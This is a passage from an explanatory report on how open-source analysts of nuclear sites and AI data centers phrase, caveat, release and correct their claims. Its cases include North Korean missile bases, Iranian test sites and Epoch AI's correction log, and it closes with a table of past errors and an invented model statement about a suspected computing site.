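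The word "deception" implied that North Korea had broken a promise. But as 38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) pointed out, the United States and North Korea had no agreement that limited the deployment of missiles or required North Korea to dismantle them. The CSIS study did not accuse North Korea of cheating or mention current improvements at more than a dozen bases. It mentioned "significant infrastructure developments" at a number of bases, but connected these with reforms that Kim had begun years before the talks.

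The newspaper correctly reported in its first sentence that American intelligence agencies had long known about the bases. A reader who saw only the headline would have missed this and might have thought that satellite images had just exposed a North Korean lie.

South Korea's presidential office called the findings "nothing new" and insisted that North Korea had never promised to dismantle Sakkanmol, according to NK News' *"Nothing new" in Monday's CSIS report on North Korean missile bases*. South Korea was negotiating with the North, so it had a reason to play down the story, but outsiders could check its claim about promises against the published statement from the June summit between Kim and President Trump. The National Interest's *What the New York Times Got Wrong About North Korea* warned that the idea that North Korea was being deceptive could help make the case for a disastrous war.

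Victor Cha and Joseph Bermudez, two of the study's three authors, did not treat the episode as their own error. In *Two-Minute Take*, Cha acknowledged that the findings were not new to governments but argued that they were new to the public. Bermudez told a reporter that the study had used "undeclared" in a general sense, not the special sense it had in the negotiations (Jung (2018), in *North Korea's Sakkanmol missile base still of great threat*).

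Bermudez's explanation is only partly convincing. The *Times* exaggerated the CSIS study, but the authors contributed to the exaggeration. The study's summary noted that North Korea would presumably have to declare these bases in any final disarmament deal, which is the sense Bermudez said the authors had not intended. Cha told the *Times* that work at the bases was continuing and that people worried Trump would accept "a bad deal", and Bermudez told the newspaper that any missile at the bases could carry a nuclear warhead.

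The Nation's *How ‘The New York Times’ Deceived the Public on North Korea* complained that the newspaper had ignored the study's closing caveat that some of the information might prove incomplete or incorrect. But that caveat would not have helped much, even at the top of the story, because it applies to nearly any study and does not address the mistake readers made. It would have been much harder to turn the study into a story about deception if its first paragraph had explained that the bases broke no promise from the June summit.

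Hanham recommends that analysts write the headline and first paragraph themselves before publishing, because most people read nothing else. Talking to more than one journalist may also help. InDepthNews cited the *Times* story as an example of what can go wrong when researchers let a single outlet publish first.

Analysts should also make a caveat specific enough that people keep it when they repeat the claim. Other people dropped "likely" from Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot and "probably" from Lewis's finding about Lavizan-3, and in both cases the sentence still made sense without the word. It is harder to remove the doubt from "the building could equally be a Bitcoin mine". Analysts should also give a margin of error with each measurement, because readers will otherwise assume the number is exact. Hanham notes that in an image with 70-centimeter pixels, a measured length may be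 off by as much as 1.4 meters.

### What data to release

If an analyst publishes the images, their dates and the calculation, others can find mistakes. Cochran could challenge the Khushab estimate because Albright and Brannan had published the picture of the ring and its diameter. Without these, he could only have said that the estimate seemed too high.

Publishing a method can help a target hide. Intelligence agencies keep signatures secret for this reason, while independent analysts explain them to win the public's trust. One analyst pointed out online that North Korean state television had left something uncensored for a single frame. The analyst was "pretty sure" that the post got the censor into deep trouble, and it probably also made later censors more careful.

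Some details are dangerous to publish. Melissa Hanham once studied a North Korean photograph of a round device, supposedly a nuclear warhead, estimating its size and examining its wires. She decided not to publish the measurements or her comparison with other warheads because they might help someone design a weapon. Readers could still learn that North Korea had displayed the device.

An analyst can also obscure part of an image without weakening the evidence. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes how the investigative group handled pictures of executed Armenian soldiers. Only the position of the bodies mattered to the investigation, so the group obscured the bodies but still showed where they lay.

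Publishing a count of a data center's cooling units is fairly safe, because the owner already knows that satellites can see them and the computers' heat must be removed. Publishing a detailed account of how to recognize training from a site's power use is riskier, because a developer could use it to work out how much its batteries must smooth that power use to hide training. An analyst could instead show the details to a few independent specialists and publish only their verdict. The public would then have to trust the specialists, so a claim that depends on a secret method deserves less confidence than one whose method anyone can repeat.

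### Three ways to correct a claim

On August 28, 2020, Albright's institute published a report about a site near the Iranian town of Abadeh, where Iran had allegedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons in the early 2000s. Less than twelve weeks later, after receiving new information and feedback, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) announced a "major revision" in the first sentence of *Abadeh is Marivan (Revised and Updated)*.

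The analysts first placed a large test explosion inside the site's support area, but now place it at a test ground about 1.5 kilometers to the northeast. They worked from Iranian photographs of the test, which came from an archive that Israel had seized. For the first version, they tried to match the terrain in the photographs to satellite images. For the new version, they also matched an earth ramp with an unusual bend that was visible in both sets of images.

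The authors also reinterpreted the photographs. They now thought Iran had been checking whether neutron detectors would survive an explosion long enough to take a reading. Iran would have needed such detectors for a "cold test", in which engineers fire a complete bomb design without weapon-grade uranium. The authors therefore concluded that Iran had been closer to one than they had first estimated.

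This is a good correction in most respects. Readers learn immediately that something has changed, and the text gives both the old and the new location. It is less clear about the earlier interpretation of the photographs and who sent the feedback. The revision also made the accusation more serious, so it was probably easier to publish than one that weakened the accusation. By contrast, the institute took nine years to admit its overestimate at Khushab.

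The IAEA had already made a different mistake about the same site. In 2011 it reported that another explosives test, from 2003, might have taken place in "the region of Marivan", on Iran's western border. Its information mentioned only "Marivan", which was a name used within the weapons program rather than a geographical location. In 2014 Iran offered to let inspectors visit the border region, where there was nothing to find, and some commentators dismissed the whole allegation. The IAEA corrected the location in December 2015. By then, Iran had used an error in one detail to discredit a claim that was otherwise well supported.

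Epoch AI corrects its figures continuously. The public log of its data center database had 404 entries by early November 2026, each with a date and most with an old and a new figure. Epoch AI generates the log automatically, so nobody chooses whether to leave out an embarrassing mistake. The log also separates growth at a site ("buildout progress") from changes in Epoch AI's estimates ("revisions").

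On October 30, Epoch cut its projection for a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39 percent, from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's log labeled the change a revision, so readers could tell that Epoch had changed its estimate and that no one had removed any chips. The log also marks guesses about owners and users. On the same day, Epoch changed the listed owner of the chips at one Chinese site from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)".

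The log's main weakness is that it gives no reasons for changes. For Wuhu, the log listed the new mix of chips, so readers could work out why the computing estimate had fallen. But it did not include the evidence that had led Epoch to change the mix, so readers could not judge whether the new figure was better than the old one.

The journalist Karen Hao fully explained a correction to her book on the AI industry. The book had compared the water that a proposed Google data center in Cerrillos, Chile, could use with the water that Cerrillos residents used. A reader, Andy Masley, questioned the comparison. Hao (2025) explained in a notice dated December 17 that a Chilean government document had given the residents' use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters. One cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the comparison was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

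Dividing the water figure by the population would have exposed the mistake. About 88,000 people live in Cerrillos, so 5.1 million liters a year would give each person about 0.16 liters a day for drinking, washing and cooking, which is less than a glass of water. The correct figure of 5.1 billion liters gives about 159 liters a day, which is plausible. Hao accepted the criticism that such a check would have prevented the error.

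The notice gives the new sentence, its page number and the arithmetic. Google's environmental report allowed for up to 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. That is 1.045 times the residents' 5.10 billion liters, so Hao now writes that the data center "could use more water than the entire population".

Critics also wanted Hao to replace the 169 liters a second, which is the most that Google could draw, with a lower figure for its likely use. Hao declined, replying that there was no agreed discount to apply and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Both points are fair, but the comparison is still between the data center's maximum use and the residents' actual use. If the data center used even 5 percent less than its maximum, it would use less water than the residents. The phrase "could use" is accurate, but many readers will remember only that the data center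 uses more water than a town.

A correction is much more useful if it shows the old wording. According to a footnote in the CSIS report on Sakkanmol, the authors modified one sentence "slightly for clarity" on June 5, 2024. That sentence now includes retired bases and support facilities among the 13 sites, while the main study describes all 13 as operating bases. Readers can't tell from the footnote whether the edit added the retired bases and support facilities, which would have changed what the researchers claimed to have found.

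### How the nuclear errors ended

The table below lists the main nuclear cases. In two of them, the North Korean tremor and the doubts about Kangson, error is probable but not certain. The times are measured to the first substantial rebuttal or correction.

| Case | Who erred | Who caught it | Main evidence | Time taken | Did the claimant withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Sea tremor, 1997 | CIA analysts and US officials | Norwegian and American seismologists | The tremor's location, far out at sea | 5 days | Partly, after more than two months |
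| Kumchang-ri tunnels, 1998 | US intelligence agencies | American visiting team | Empty, unsuitable tunnels | 9 months | Yes |
| Iraqi bomb test, 2001 | *Sunday Times*, Jasani | Pabian, later with Wallace | Farmland and a highway in the images; seismic data | Unclear | BBC version still uncorrected in 2022 |
| Reactor power at Khushab, 2006 | Albright and Brannan | Cochran | Dimensions of real reactors, later the cooling towers | Under 7 weeks | Lowered in stages; admitted in 2015 |
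| Textile mill at Al-Hasakah, 2009 | IAEA investigators | Lewis, Krüger and Erokhina | The builder's account, supplier's records | About 2 years | Not publicly |
| China's 3,000 warheads, 2011 | Karber and students | Kulacki, Lewis, Kristensen and Zhang | Origin of the figures, plutonium stocks | Months | No |
| Location of Marivan, 2011 | IAEA | IAEA | Reassessment of its information | 4 years | Corrected the location |
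| Lavizan-3, 2015 | Iranian exile group | Baxter, Lewis and Krüger | No sign of digging, a recent visitor | Within the year | No |
| New buildings at Khushab, 2015 | Albright's institute and a Twitter user | Albright's institute | Coal conveyor | About 2 years | Institute did |
| North Korean tremor of 2010 | Zhang and Wen | Kim, Richards and colleagues | Low P/S ratio | 2 to 3 years | Unclear |
| Doubts about Kangson, 2018–2020 | Madden and Heinonen | Lewis's team and NK Pro | North Korea's photographs of centrifuges | 4 to 6 years | Heinonen did not |
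| Abadeh test ground, 2020 | Albright and colleagues | The same authors, after feedback | Bent ramp in photographs and satellite images | Under 12 weeks | Corrected the location, kept the main claim |

The claimants in these cases changed their minds most readily when they had gathered the new evidence themselves. American officials accepted the result at Kumchang-ri because their own team had walked through the tunnels, and Albright's institute dropped its concern about the new buildings at Khushab after buying a sharper image. Outsiders' rebuttals came faster in several cases but seldom led to a prompt withdrawal. This may be partly because accepting a rival's rebuttal is more embarrassing than announcing new evidence of one's own.

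An analyst can make a claim easier to withdraw later by stating at the outset what evidence would refute it, because accepting the result of a test they named in public looks less like a defeat. Cochran set such a test when he predicted the size of the cooling towers at Khushab.

### A model statement about a suspected AI site

The following statement shows how an analyst might follow this advice. The place, owner, images and figures are all invented.

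> **A large computing site near Eastmoor, purpose unknown.** A new building near Eastmoor probably holds computers. There is no evidence that anyone is training an AI model there or that the owner has broken any rule, so this statement does not name the owner. *Observation.* Satellite images from April 12 and September 3, 2026, show a windowless hall of about 18,000 square meters, a new substation and 60 air-cooled chillers. Two people counted the chillers separately and agreed. No backup generators are visible. In a heat image from the night of June 9, about 40 of the chillers were warm. *Inference.* Each chiller can probably remove about 1.6 megawatts of heat. After dividing by 1.2 to allow for other sources of heat, the 60 chillers could support 80 megawatts of IT power, with a likely range of 57 to 112. The computers may use much less. *Rival explanations.* A Bitcoin mine would look much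 the same, and the lack of generators fits a mine slightly better than a data center with customers. The computers could also be storing files, running websites or serving users of a finished AI model. Some of the chillers may be for a later expansion. *Confidence.* The chance that this is a computing site is about 90 percent. If it is, the chance that it holds AI chips is about 40 percent, which makes 36 percent overall. Both figures are judgments. We give no estimate for training because none of the observations is evidence for or against it. *The owner's reply.* The registered owner received a draft on September 14 and had ten days to respond. The company replied that it rents computers to businesses and would not name them. Such confidentiality is common and is not evidence of wrongdoing. *What would change this conclusion.* Delivery records for Bitcoin-mining machines would make AI work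 there much less likely. Records for AI servers would make it much more likely, but would not show that anyone was training a model. Showing training would take the operator's logs, or detailed power readings that specialists could compare with known training runs. Even proof of training would not show a violation unless a rule required the owner to report it and the regulator confirmed that the owner had not. *Data and corrections.* The images, the chiller count and the full calculation accompany this statement. Any correction will appear at the top, with its date, the old wording and the reason for the change. We will review the statement on March 1, 2027, even if nobody has challenged it.
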